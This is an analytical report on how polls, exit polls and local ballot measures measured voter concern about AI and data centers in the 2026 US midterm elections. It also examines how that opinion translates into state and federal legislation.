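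The clearest sign that a party owns AI as an issue would be the other party's supporters saying that it would handle AI better than their own party. A national lead can't show this, because it can come entirely from the leading party's own supporters and independents. Pollsters could check this by reporting how many Republicans trust Democrats on AI and how many Democrats trust Republicans, then comparing those figures with the equivalent ones for health care or crime.

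### Data centers are a better candidate

Voters could more easily link AI to one party if the parties disagreed about it more. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI Skeptic) to 5 (AI Booster), based on votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

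The scores depend on how Newsweek interpreted each lawmaker's statements, and similar party averages can hide strong disagreement within each party. Still, they suggest why a voter might know which party to trust on data centers but not on AI safety. Ordinary Republicans are less enthusiastic about data centers than Republican lawmakers are. In Navigator's September survey, 53% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats opposed building a data center in their community.

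The strongest claim that one party has an advantage on the issue comes from an exit poll that Hart Research conducted for Climate Power. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that battleground voters favored Democrats by 21 points on AI data centers, whereas neither party had an edge in August. By 56% to 20%, these voters also thought that Trump and his party were giving data centers priority over the public.

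Democrats had spent heavily to bring this about. Campaigns and outside groups spent $311 million on ads mentioning AI data centers, of which $234 million came from Democrats and $71 million from Republicans, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact cited in the same article.

Democrats' general popularity probably doesn't explain all of their 21-point lead on data centers. In *Building Energy Affordability into Campaigns' Messaging* (2026), Garin and Campbell of Hart Research reported on a survey of 51 mostly competitive House districts, where voters preferred Democrats for Congress by 49% to 43%. If the battleground voters in November were similar, the lead on data centers was about 15 points larger than general popularity alone would produce. But the House district survey was from around June, and Democrats had become more popular by the fall.

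Climate Power also had a stake in the result. Its founders were the Sierra Club, the League of Conservation Voters and the advocacy arm of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, according to Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026). Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) reported that the group advised Democrats in August on how to benefit from the backlash. In November, the group published a poll showing that Democrats had done so. NJTODAY.NEWS does not give the wording of the question or the number of people interviewed. A question about making data centers cover their own costs would suit Democrats better than one about building them. People who had just voted for a Democrat may also have been more willing to credit the party on any subject.

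The Rainey Center's poll found the parties tied on data centers, at 38% each. That group has a point of view too, since it argues that opposition to data centers rests on misinformation. Without the wording of both questions, we can't tell from the two results how far ahead Democrats were.

Voters may not associate the issue with either national party. Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026) found that people trusted governors and renewable energy companies on data centers more than they trusted either party, whether in Washington or in their own state. A governor who takes on data centers could earn trust that doesn't extend to their party's candidates for Congress.

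A party that voters trust on data centers might also gain trust on an older issue. EDF Action's *EDF Battleground Survey Memo* (2026) reports that messages about clean energy and holding utilities and data centers accountable could change which party voters preferred on the cost of living. If so, talking about data centers may have helped put Democrats ahead on prices, and they didn't simply inherit worried voters because of an existing lead. But this result comes from an environmental advocacy group's message test, not from the campaign itself.

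### Can a politician claim automation?

A candidate who wants to own AI as a jobs issue has to persuade workers that government should protect them from technology. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in ten countries to test how workers respond to a promise of such protection (*Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*).

The researchers showed each person an excerpt from a candidate's speech. The candidate promised to protect workers against offshoring, against automation and AI, or against changes in what consumers buy. Each promise came in three styles. One had no added rhetoric, one used populist language, which sets ordinary people against an elite, and one combined populist language with appeals to ethnic or national identity. Comparing the nine versions let the researchers separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the rhetoric.

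People were less supportive of protecting workers against technology than against the other two threats, which fits the weaker response to new technology in Di Tella and Rodrik's factory stories. But in the ten-country experiment, workers who felt vulnerable to technology responded well to all three styles of message. The clerk would probably like a candidate who promised, in any of the three styles, to protect her from AI. The warehouse supervisor, who blames imports, would probably prefer the promise about offshoring.

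This gives candidates a reason to talk about lost jobs without mentioning AI, even when they have it in mind. They would reach both workers, but a pollster would find it harder to tell whether voters wanted anything done about AI.

The experiment doesn't show that either American party could own automation as an issue. Voters can like a candidate's promise without trusting that candidate's party more than its rival, and both parties can promise to protect workers. *Issue Ownership Stability and Change* (Walgrave, Lefevere and Nuytemans, 2009) used an online experiment in Belgium to study how parties claim issues by appearing in the media. A researcher could show Americans the same AI proposal from either a Democrat or a Republican and later ask which party they trust on AI. If each party gained only among its own supporters, the proposal would have strengthened party loyalty without giving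 either party ownership of the issue.

Researchers disagree about how ready the public is to divide over AI. In a later study, Borwein and colleagues sorted about 6,000 American and Canadian adults into four groups by how they expected AI to affect prices, products and jobs. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred to give workers retraining and other help adapting. These beliefs were already associated with party preferences, which would make them easier for politicians to exploit.

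Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, started from the opposite observation, that AI had not become strongly polarizing. They ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and concluded that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. The two findings are compatible if people's beliefs lean toward one party before politicians start fighting over AI. A party that then made AI its own issue could win its supporters' trust while giving the other party's worried voters a reason to stay away.

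## Why did measures of the November 2026 election disagree about AI?

In October 2026, 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. In NBC's exit poll a few weeks later, 56% said AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Both results can be right, because the October question made people choose one issue, while the exit poll let them rate several. It is harder to tell whether data centers changed who won, because voters were turning to Democrats for many other reasons.

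### Seven measures of one election

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported NBC's October result. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) compiled the exit polls and a TrueDot survey that OpenAI paid for. The Cygnal result comes from Mills's report of what the firm's founder, Brent Buchanan, said at a webinar a week after the election.

| Measure | Who answered | Question, as reported | Result |
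|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News poll, October | Voters | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centers 3% |
| TrueDot, October 29 | 1,952 registered voters | Most important issue in their vote | Data centers 3%, 14th of 15 issues |
| Cygnal, after the election | Voters | What drove their vote | AI 1%, last |
| NBC News exit poll | People who voted | How big a factor AI and data centers were in their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
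| AP Voter Poll | People who voted | The same for AI data centers | About 25% crucial |
| CBS News exit poll | People who voted | Support or opposition to a data center in their community | 76% opposed |
| Local ballot measures | Voters in places that held one | Usually whether to restrict or allow data centers | Side opposing development won 40 of 41 |

Some of the results concern different things. Cygnal's 1% was for AI, while NBC's 3% was for AI data centers. A resident who likes chatbots but objects to a data center near her house could pick "AI data centers" in NBC's poll but not "AI" in Cygnal's. Cygnal's 1% is also harder to interpret than the other figures because Mills doesn't give the poll's sample size or exact question.

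Differences between the samples can't explain the gap between 3% and 56%. TrueDot interviewed registered voters, some of whom didn't vote, whereas exit pollsters interview people who did. But even if only half of registered voters had turned out, and everyone who named data centers had voted, those people would have made up 6% of the electorate.

Chance can't explain the gap of more than 50 points either. The national results in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) come from about 79,500 people, or about half as many for some questions, and sampling error in samples that large is far smaller than the gap. However, American television networks have long shared exit-poll interviews, so similar figures from two networks may not independently confirm each other.

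### Choosing an issue and rating an issue

Voters in NBC's exit poll called many issues a crucial or major factor. Lundry reports that 90% said so of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. Adding the 56% for AI and data centers brings the total to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues this way. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue".

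Here are 100 invented voters whose answers fit Cygnal's 1%, NBC's 56% and the 76% who opposed a local data center.

| Number of voters | What drove their vote most | AI and data centers as a factor | A data center nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Crucial | Opposes |
| 22 | Cost of living | Crucial | Opposes |
| 33 | Government corruption | Major | Opposes |
| 20 | Immigration | Minor | Opposes |
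| 24 | The economy | Not a factor | Doesn't oppose |

When pollsters let each voter give only one reason, 1% name AI. When they ask every voter to rate AI and data centers, 56% call them crucial or major. These results are consistent because a voter can put the cost of living first and also call data centers crucial, as 22 do. A homeowner who blames a data center for her electricity bill could be one of them.

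Some of the 56% may be people who overstated an issue's influence on their vote because the question named it. TrueDot tested this with a split-ballot experiment. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only the people who said yes how much. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote.

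With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance is very unlikely to produce a 24-point difference. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but TrueDot published both results, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. If NBC's 56% shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 32%, but this is a rough guide because NBC asked about AI and data centers in general, not about candidates' positions on them.

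The yes-or-no question may come closer to measuring whether data centers changed votes. A woman who has voted for Democrats for thirty years might call data centers a major factor because she cares about the issue, even if no position on data centers could have made her vote Republican. If she were asked whether candidates' positions influenced her vote at all, she might realize they hadn't.

A small group of voters can still decide a close race, because each person who switches parties takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If 3% of voters switch, the margin changes by 6 points. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about 5 points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Data centers could have decided that race if 3% of Ohio voters chose Brown because of them and would otherwise have chosen Husted. If most of those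 voters were already Democrats, the effect was much smaller.

### Wanting a crackdown without voting for one

Few of Cygnal's respondents voted mainly because of AI, but people evidently have opinions about how government should treat the industry. The respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on. In another national poll, Cygnal (2026) found that 86% of voters supported laws requiring AI data centers to pay for their own expansion of the electricity grid.

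TrueDot's respondents gave data centers somewhat more weight when asked about the next Congress. While 3% named data centers as the top issue in their vote, 10% picked them as a priority for Washington in 2027. The economy got 38% and grocery costs 27%.

A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue by itself, whereas voters in a race for Congress have to weigh a candidate's position on data centers against everything else about that candidate. On a local measure about data centers, the vote of someone who barely cares about them counts as much as the vote of someone who cares about little else. A lopsided result therefore shows what voters want but doesn't measure how much they care about it.

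The share of voters who chose a candidate for governor or senator but left the data center question blank would be a rough sign of how much voters care about the issue. Election officials have these counts, and researchers could compare them with the blanks on other local questions, such as school taxes.

### Forty of 41, or 46 of 47?

The count of 41 measures comes from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction or made it easier. In the one exception, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments.

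Lundry counted 47 measures, of which the side wanting restrictions won 46. His tracker, described in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes a measure when "the question itself is about data centers". This covers bans, rezonings, agreements with developers, advisory questions and requirements for voter approval written to stop a data center. Ballotpedia's category seems to include some different measures. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) includes a Kansas ban on certain battery storage systems among its 41 measures.

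The two lists probably share most of their measures. Lundry and Ballotpedia both count 13 measures on which a yes vote meant allowing a data center, and all 13 failed. Lundry also counts 21 measures in Ohio, as does *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), which uses the total of 41. Lundry's six extra measures were therefore probably ones outside Ohio on which a yes vote meant a restriction.

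Other totals differ because writers counted different things or published early. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, counted towns, and Wilmington, Ohio, alone had four measures. The day after the election, Reason reported that the anti-data-center side had won all but two of 41 measures. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, reported that all but one of 47 measures had passed, with eight still being counted, and elsewhere that 44 of 47 had passed. "Passed" can't be the right word in either case, because by Lundry's count only 33 measures passed. Opponents of data centers won the other 13 by voting no.

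### What the local landslides measure

Counting wins makes opinion look more one-sided than it is. If 70% of voters in each of 47 towns wanted restrictions, restrictions would win in all 47. Lundry reports that the side wanting restrictions took 73% of about 260,000 votes. That is close to the 76% of voters nationwide who told exit pollsters they opposed a data center in their community, so the local votes and the exit polls largely agree about voters' position on data centers.

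The places that voted on data centers weren't a random sample of the country, though. People are more likely to organize a petition where a developer has made a proposal and many neighbors dislike it. In Wilmington, residents collected enough signatures to challenge four rezonings after the city council opened about 546 acres to data centers, and voters overturned all four by about 80%. That doesn't show how a town that had no proposal, or one that badly needed tax revenue, would have voted. The vote total is also small compared with the roughly 2.3 million votes that Brown alone received in Ohio.

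What the measures proposed mattered too.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on allowing data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rule on procedure that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

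The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions on data centers seeking a tax break and won 87%. The procedural rules were much less popular than the rest, perhaps because voters didn't connect them with data centers or because they disliked new rules for every large development. About 75% of Harwood's 430 voters rejected its procedural rule. Without Harwood, the average for procedural rules rises to 57%. The measures were in different towns, so the table doesn't show how much a different question would have changed a town's vote.

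A Stockton University poll asked the same New Jersey voters about data centers in different places. They split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. A national question and a local ballot can therefore produce very different results even when nobody changes their mind.

Mills also quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the measures. If Persily is right, many people voted against data centers and for Republican candidates on the same day.

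### Did data centers cost candidates their seats?

Some prominent critics of data centers won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) cites Democrats whose platforms included hard-line positions on data centers and who ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. CBS News reports that opposition to data centers helped Democratic candidates, since most people who opposed the centers backed Democrats.

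Party loyalty could produce that pattern even if data centers affected no one's vote. The table combines ABC's figures for party and vote with CBS's figures for opposition, as Lundry gives them.

| | Share of voters | Opposed a local data center | Voted Democratic for the House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 34% | 87% | 98% |
| Independents and others | 33% | 78% | 56% |
| Republicans | 33% | 62% | 6% |

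If opponents of data centers had voted exactly as everyone else did within each of these groups, Democrats would still have won about 59% of opponents and only 38% of other voters, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers. So a gap of about 21 points wouldn't be evidence that opposition to data centers influenced votes. A better test would be whether independents who opposed data centers voted Democratic more often than other independents. Even then, the difference might come from a third attitude, such as disapproval of President Trump.

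Navigator Research's *Trump Disapproval and Regret Fueled the Blue Wave* (2026) found that most midterm voters disapproved of Trump and that nearly half gave him an F. Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026) reported that voters preferred Democrats on the economy and almost every other issue. In Echelon Insights' *November 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026), voters most often said that the cost of living (90%), gas prices (89%) and the Iran war (87%) had contributed to the Republican defeat. In a year like that, many Republicans who supported data centers would have lost anyway.

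Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. To judge that figure, we need to know what share of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would have about a 40% chance of including 13 or more. If 60% were, the chance would be about 3%, and Newsweek's result would be striking. Newsweek could publish this comparison using scores it already has.

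Newsweek's figure for the Senate is weaker still. It reported that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. The figure reaches 60% only if it includes a third senator, who received large donations from the AI industry.

Slade and colleagues made a similar argument based on winning candidates. They found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a federal moratorium on data centers, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. They didn't count the losing candidates who had supported one. If most Democrats in competitive districts supported a moratorium, many of them would have won in a strong Democratic year whether or not that position helped them.

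### Why Democrats with data center ads may have done worse

Reason reported that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributed this to candidates of both parties turning against data centers, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out by opposing them.

There is good evidence that both parties became more critical of data centers. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, in which both parties moved from mostly positive comments to significantly negative ones. Republicans were more negative than Democrats. In Wyoming, a Republican won an August primary for the House after promising in ads to "stop data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

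But if both candidates in a race opposed data centers, ads on the subject should have made little difference, rather than making Democrats do worse. A more likely explanation is that campaigns advertise most in close races. A Democrat in a safe district can win by 40 points without running any ads about data centers, while one in a swing district may run many and win by two. Comparing the two would make almost any ad look harmful. Reason doesn't say what "worse" meant or whether the comparison adjusted for how competitive the races were.

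The ads may also have taken money from messages that would have persuaded more people, even if their own message was popular. Reason notes that operatives from both parties told the New York Post before the election that messages against data centers were performing poorly. In Blue Rose's earlier test, a message about data centers and electricity bills also did worse than most.

Researchers could learn more by comparing how places changed between elections. Suppose the Democratic share of the vote rose by 8 points in precincts near proposed data centers and by 6 points in similar precincts elsewhere. The national swing affected both groups, so the extra 2 points would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of living near a proposed data center, provided the two groups had moved together in earlier elections. To estimate the effect of ads, researchers could compare neighboring counties in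 the same district that receive different television stations, because voters there had the same candidates but saw different amounts of advertising about data centers.

### Did anger at data centers feed anger at prices?

Reason also argued that anger about data centers was "feeding more generalized anger about higher prices". Its evidence was that voters' main worry about data centers was electricity prices and that the cost of living was the top concern in NBC's October poll. Both could be true even if voters were already angry about groceries and rent and data centers had made them no angrier.

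Lundry suggested that the influence mostly ran the other way. He called 2026 an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see and vote against. Residents can vote down a data center they expect to raise their bills, but they have no such vote on grocery prices.

The timing supports Lundry's account of where the anger began. Inflation has been the top issue in YouGov's polling since 2022, well before most Americans turned against data centers. Data centers could still have made that anger worse. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters thought they would pay more for electricity if a data center opened nearby.

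Many people also objected to data centers for reasons other than electricity bills. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher bills as their main worry about data centers, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Talking Points Memo reports that when University of Massachusetts researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their views in their own words, 28% raised environmental concerns and 15% raised quality of life. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes April polling in which people cared more about effects on the community than about power bills. Someone who opposes a data center because of noise or water use has no obvious reason to become angrier about food prices.

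Overlap in the exit polls between concern about the cost of living and concern about AI can't settle the question. In NBC's poll, 89% of voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor and 56% said the same of AI and data centers, so at least 45% of all voters gave both answers, even if the two concerns were unrelated.

Researchers could test these claims better by interviewing residents of many towns about prices and data centers, then interviewing the same people again after developers announced projects in some of those towns but before any bills changed. If anger about prices grew more in the towns with new projects than in similar towns without them, that would support Reason's claim. If the residents who were angriest about prices in the first interviews were the quickest to oppose the projects, that would support Lundry's. Both could happen, and the interviews would show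 which effect was larger.

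## How well do these measures predict what legislatures will do?

Polls help predict which subjects lawmakers will take up and which way they will lean, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a particular bill will become law. When residents vote down a data center, they decide the matter themselves, but most other rules about AI have to get through a legislature, where a popular bill can fail for reasons that have little to do with public opinion.

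### Five steps from opinion to law

| Step | What a forecaster needs to know | Most useful survey measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Will lawmakers spend time on the subject? | Most-important-problem questions and issue lists |
| Bill | What will the bill regulate? | Attribution questions and open-ended reasons |
| Committee | Will the chair let the bill out? | Usually none |
| Vote | Could a yes or no vote cost lawmakers support at home? | Position, measured by state or district |
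| Signature | Does the governor or president want the bill? | Position among the executive's own voters |

Attribution matters at the second step because it shows a lawmaker what to regulate. If homeowners blame data centers for their electricity bills, a state senator can propose a separate rate for data centers, but she would propose something different if they blame the power company's profits. Polls are least useful for predicting what happens in committee, where a chair can shelve a bill without a vote and few voters will hear about it.

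A bill has to clear all five steps to become law. If it had an 80% chance at each, its chance of becoming law would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

In 2004, the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner compared decades of Gallup's most-important-problem answers with the subjects of congressional hearings and laws. The public's priorities matched the hearings closely and the laws less closely, as you would expect if bills face more obstacles than hearings. They also found that Congress works on many problems at once while the public concentrates on a few, so a subject can get hearings, and even laws, when only 1% of adults name it.

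Answers to the "most important problem" question don't show lawmakers what people want done, though. Two people could both answer "AI", one because she fears for her job and the other because he thinks the country is falling behind China. In later work (2015), Jennings and Wlezien found that these answers are a poor substitute for asking people what policy they want.

### How often do legislatures follow the public?

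Most published research finds that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy, and a larger one on salient issues. *Democracy's Denominator* suggests that this finding may depend on which issues researchers study. Across hundreds of issues on the national agenda from 1947 to 2000, it found little or no relationship between opinion and policy. Pollsters tend to ask about subjects already in the news, so studies based on poll questions leave out many issues that few people follow.

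Another approach is to check whether a state's law is the one most of its people want. Lax and Phillips (2012) checked this for 39 policies across the states and found a match about half the time. Matsusaka (2010) looked at ten high-profile issues in all 50 states and found that states had the majority's preferred policy 59% of the time, only 9 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random.

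Part of the mismatch may come from old laws that nobody has updated, so votes on new laws are a fairer test of whether lawmakers follow opinion. In some states, citizens can collect signatures to force a referendum on a law the legislature has passed. The result in each district shows what its voters wanted on the same question their legislator voted on. Matsusaka (2024), an early draft of a study comparing these results with legislators' votes, covers 32 laws in nine states and 4,094 votes by legislators. The published version, Matsusaka (2025), reports that legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time.

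That figure may be too low for ordinary bills, because people are more likely to petition against a law when they think voters will reject it. Even so, lawmakers went against their own voters about a third of the time on laws controversial enough to reach a ballot.

Larger majorities seem to have more influence. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* (2018) examined seven health and immigration policies and found that states were more likely to change a law to match opinion when the majority was larger. If this holds for AI, it favors opponents of data centers. About three-quarters of midterm voters opposed having one in their community, whereas in September Americans viewed AI itself unfavorably by only 51% to 42%.

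Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several countries and argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that organized business usually gets its way on technical issues that few voters follow. Once more voters pay attention, politicians have more to lose by siding with business. By this argument, companies should do better in disputes over how to audit an AI model than in disputes over a data center next to a school.

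Organized groups can also affect which problems lawmakers take up. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress turned quickly to the deficit, although the public was also worried about unemployment and foreclosures. *The Power of Economic Interests* attributes this to interest groups, which play an important part in setting the agenda. Worry about AI that voters express as worry about jobs could likewise get less attention if lawmakers hear mostly from companies that want to talk about competition with China.

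### Laws that passed while AI was at 1%

In July 2025, when almost nobody named AI as the country's top problem, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Someone relying on the most-important-problem question would have expected senators to feel free to vote either way.

However, senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear it would fail. Some senators may also have been defending their states' right to make their own laws, whatever they thought of AI, since governors and state attorneys general had objected to the moratorium. Four months later, Republicans were promoting similar language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

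California and New York then enacted laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Both laws require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

These laws show that a legislature can act on AI even when few people name it as a top problem. They are weaker evidence that lawmakers had detected hidden concern about AI. Legislators may have known from other polls that most people wanted AI regulated, or a few legislators may have cared about it themselves and found little opposition among voters. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right, but interviews with the sponsors might help.

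The content of the laws fits Culpepper's argument better than their passage does. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and a year later signed one that relied mainly on disclosure. Companies couldn't prevent a law, but they may have had more influence over its details because few voters were following those details.

### Governors who changed course

Governors responded to the backlash against data centers faster than most legislatures. In 2025, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, promoted his state as a global hub for Google's AI data centers. Desjardins and Anderson reported on PBS NewsHour that by August 2026 he had paused data center construction and was saying that developers "basically dug their own graves". His Democratic opponent had made data centers a central issue and called the change an election-time ploy.

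In Pennsylvania, the parties were reversed. Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, had generally supported data centers until his Republican opponent criticized him for being too favorable to technology companies. Brookings reports that he then signed an executive order setting new rules for approving data centers. In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate for governor, David Crowley, opposed a moratorium but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

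Gallup's 1% figure gave no reason to expect these changes. Polls on local data centers would have been more useful, because they showed opposition growing in both parties. But all three politicians also had a rival attacking them on the issue. To find out whether the attacks mattered, a researcher would have to compare these politicians with governors who faced similar public opinion but no such rival.

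An executive order doesn't need a committee hearing or a vote, so a governor can react to a poll within weeks. It is also easier to undo than a law, since the next governor can usually revoke it. Democrats won the Texas governorship in November, so Abbott's successor will decide what happens to his policy.

### What lawmakers think voters want

Lawmakers act on their impression of public opinion, which may be wrong or out of date. In April 2026, Punchbowl News and the public affairs firm LSG asked senior congressional staff which issues would matter most to Americans deciding how to vote in November. Each person could pick three. The table shows some of the answers, from Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*.

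| Issue | Democrats | Republicans | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Economy | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Health care | 55% | 20% | 37% |
| Energy | 8% | 19% | 14% |
| AI and data centers | 7% | 5% | 6% |

The 6% is the share of staffers who expected AI and data centers to be among the public's top three issues, not an estimate of how many voters cared about them. The figure could have been 0% if every staffer had predicted the ranking correctly, because AI didn't reach the top three in polls that made voters choose among issues.

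So the 94% who left AI out were probably right about its rank, but some may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. An aide who thinks voters care mainly about prices might advise a senator to ignore data centers, and an opponent could then blame the senator for higher electricity bills. By August, the National Republican Senatorial Committee was calling data centers a "sleeper issue" for the whole election, in a letter quoted by Desjardins and Anderson.

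Staffers who expected anger over data centers to show up as anger over electricity bills could have picked energy or the cost of living instead. As with Gallup's question, nobody asked them why they made their choices.

Offices have other ways to learn about opinion. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), which drew on interviews and a survey of congressional staff, found that offices record constituents' messages in databases and also seek out the views of particular stakeholders. The choice of label matters here too, because a search for letters about AI will miss the homeowner's letter about a data center if an aide filed it under "energy". The insurance clerk's worries won't be in the database at all, because she has told nobody in Congress about them.

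Impressions can also change quickly. In September, McDaniel found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before, though he warned that the process might be slow (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). A forecast based on April's staff survey would have been out of date by then.

### What lawmakers have done since the election

Most state legislatures don't meet until January, so lawmakers spent the month after the election mainly drafting and filing bills. Most of the governors they will work with have promised to act. ABC News reported that of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races had been called by November 6, 32 supported regulating data centers more strongly or restricting them, including 12 who supported bans or moratoriums. Those counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security firm.

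| State | Before the election | As of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | The legislature passed a moratorium and the governor vetoed it. | A senator has refiled the moratorium, and a new governor takes office in January. |
| New York | The governor paused new very large data centers by executive order. | A bill with stricter rules is on its way to her desk. |
| Colorado | Two competing data center bills died. | Legislators are drafting new bills, including a moratorium, and the governor-elect has promised to sign regulation. |
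| Virginia | Lawmakers filed several moratorium bills. | The session starts in January. |

Dalban (2026) describes the New York case in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, and The Denver Focal's *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026) describes the Colorado case. Virginia Mercury's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026) reports that some Virginia lawmakers thought the governor's plan was too weak.

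In Maine, the effect of a proposed data center moratorium depends on more than a change of governor. Butts (2026), in *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*, explains that the new bill would pause large data centers until November 1, 2027. It could take effect immediately if two-thirds of both chambers supported it. Ordinary laws in Maine take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns, so if the session ran until mid-June and the bill passed by a simple majority, the moratorium would begin in mid-September and last about seven weeks. A forecaster who correctly predicted that the bill would pass but ignored the vote margin could badly misjudge its effect.

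Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, but President Trump can veto their bills. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this division of power to favor lighter regulation than many new members want.

*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes several proposals that could return. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts pay their associated grid costs. The bipartisan GRID Act would bar new data centers that need at least 20 megawatts from connecting to the grid. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting construction of new AI data centers.

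Agreement that data centers should pay their own way hasn't been enough so far. Republicans proposed a Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have required states to consider standards for dividing up the electricity costs of data centers. Senate Democrats blocked it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless". In a poll, large majorities in both parties would say that data centers should pay their own way, but that result wouldn't show that lawmakers who agree might vote down each other's bills.

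### How the label shapes the law

How people word a concern affects which laws could satisfy them. A lawmaker who hears complaints about electricity bills can try to lower those bills without doing anything about AI.

| What a voter might say | Laws that respond to it | What those laws leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| "My electricity bill keeps going up." | Separate rates for data centers, charges for grid upgrades | Layoffs and the safety of AI models |
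| "They'll use up our water." | Zoning rules, water reporting, moratoriums | Data centers in other places |
| "They made the deal in secret." | Limits on nondisclosure agreements | The companies' power in national politics |
| "AI could cause a disaster." | Published safety plans, incident reports, outside audits | Electricity bills and local water use |
| "AI will take my job." | Labor protections | Where companies build data centers |

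Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, examined 473 data center bills from the 2026 state legislative sessions. Almost 90% were meant to investigate or address the problems data centers cause, or at least reflected less enthusiasm for building them. Bernard, who tracks these bills for an environmental justice group, notes that dislike of AI itself motivates many activists but is almost entirely absent from the state bills. In Congress, by contrast, at least 13 of 43 data center bills mentioned AI in their titles.

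State lawmakers have practical reasons to treat data centers as buildings. They already control zoning and utility rates, and data centers need permits. Brookings points out that technology companies, by contrast, largely control how they release AI. A Maine legislator can regulate a building in Maine much more easily than a model trained in another state. When the two Maine senators announced their plans, they talked about electric bills, water and jobs at the facilities, and neither mentioned AI.

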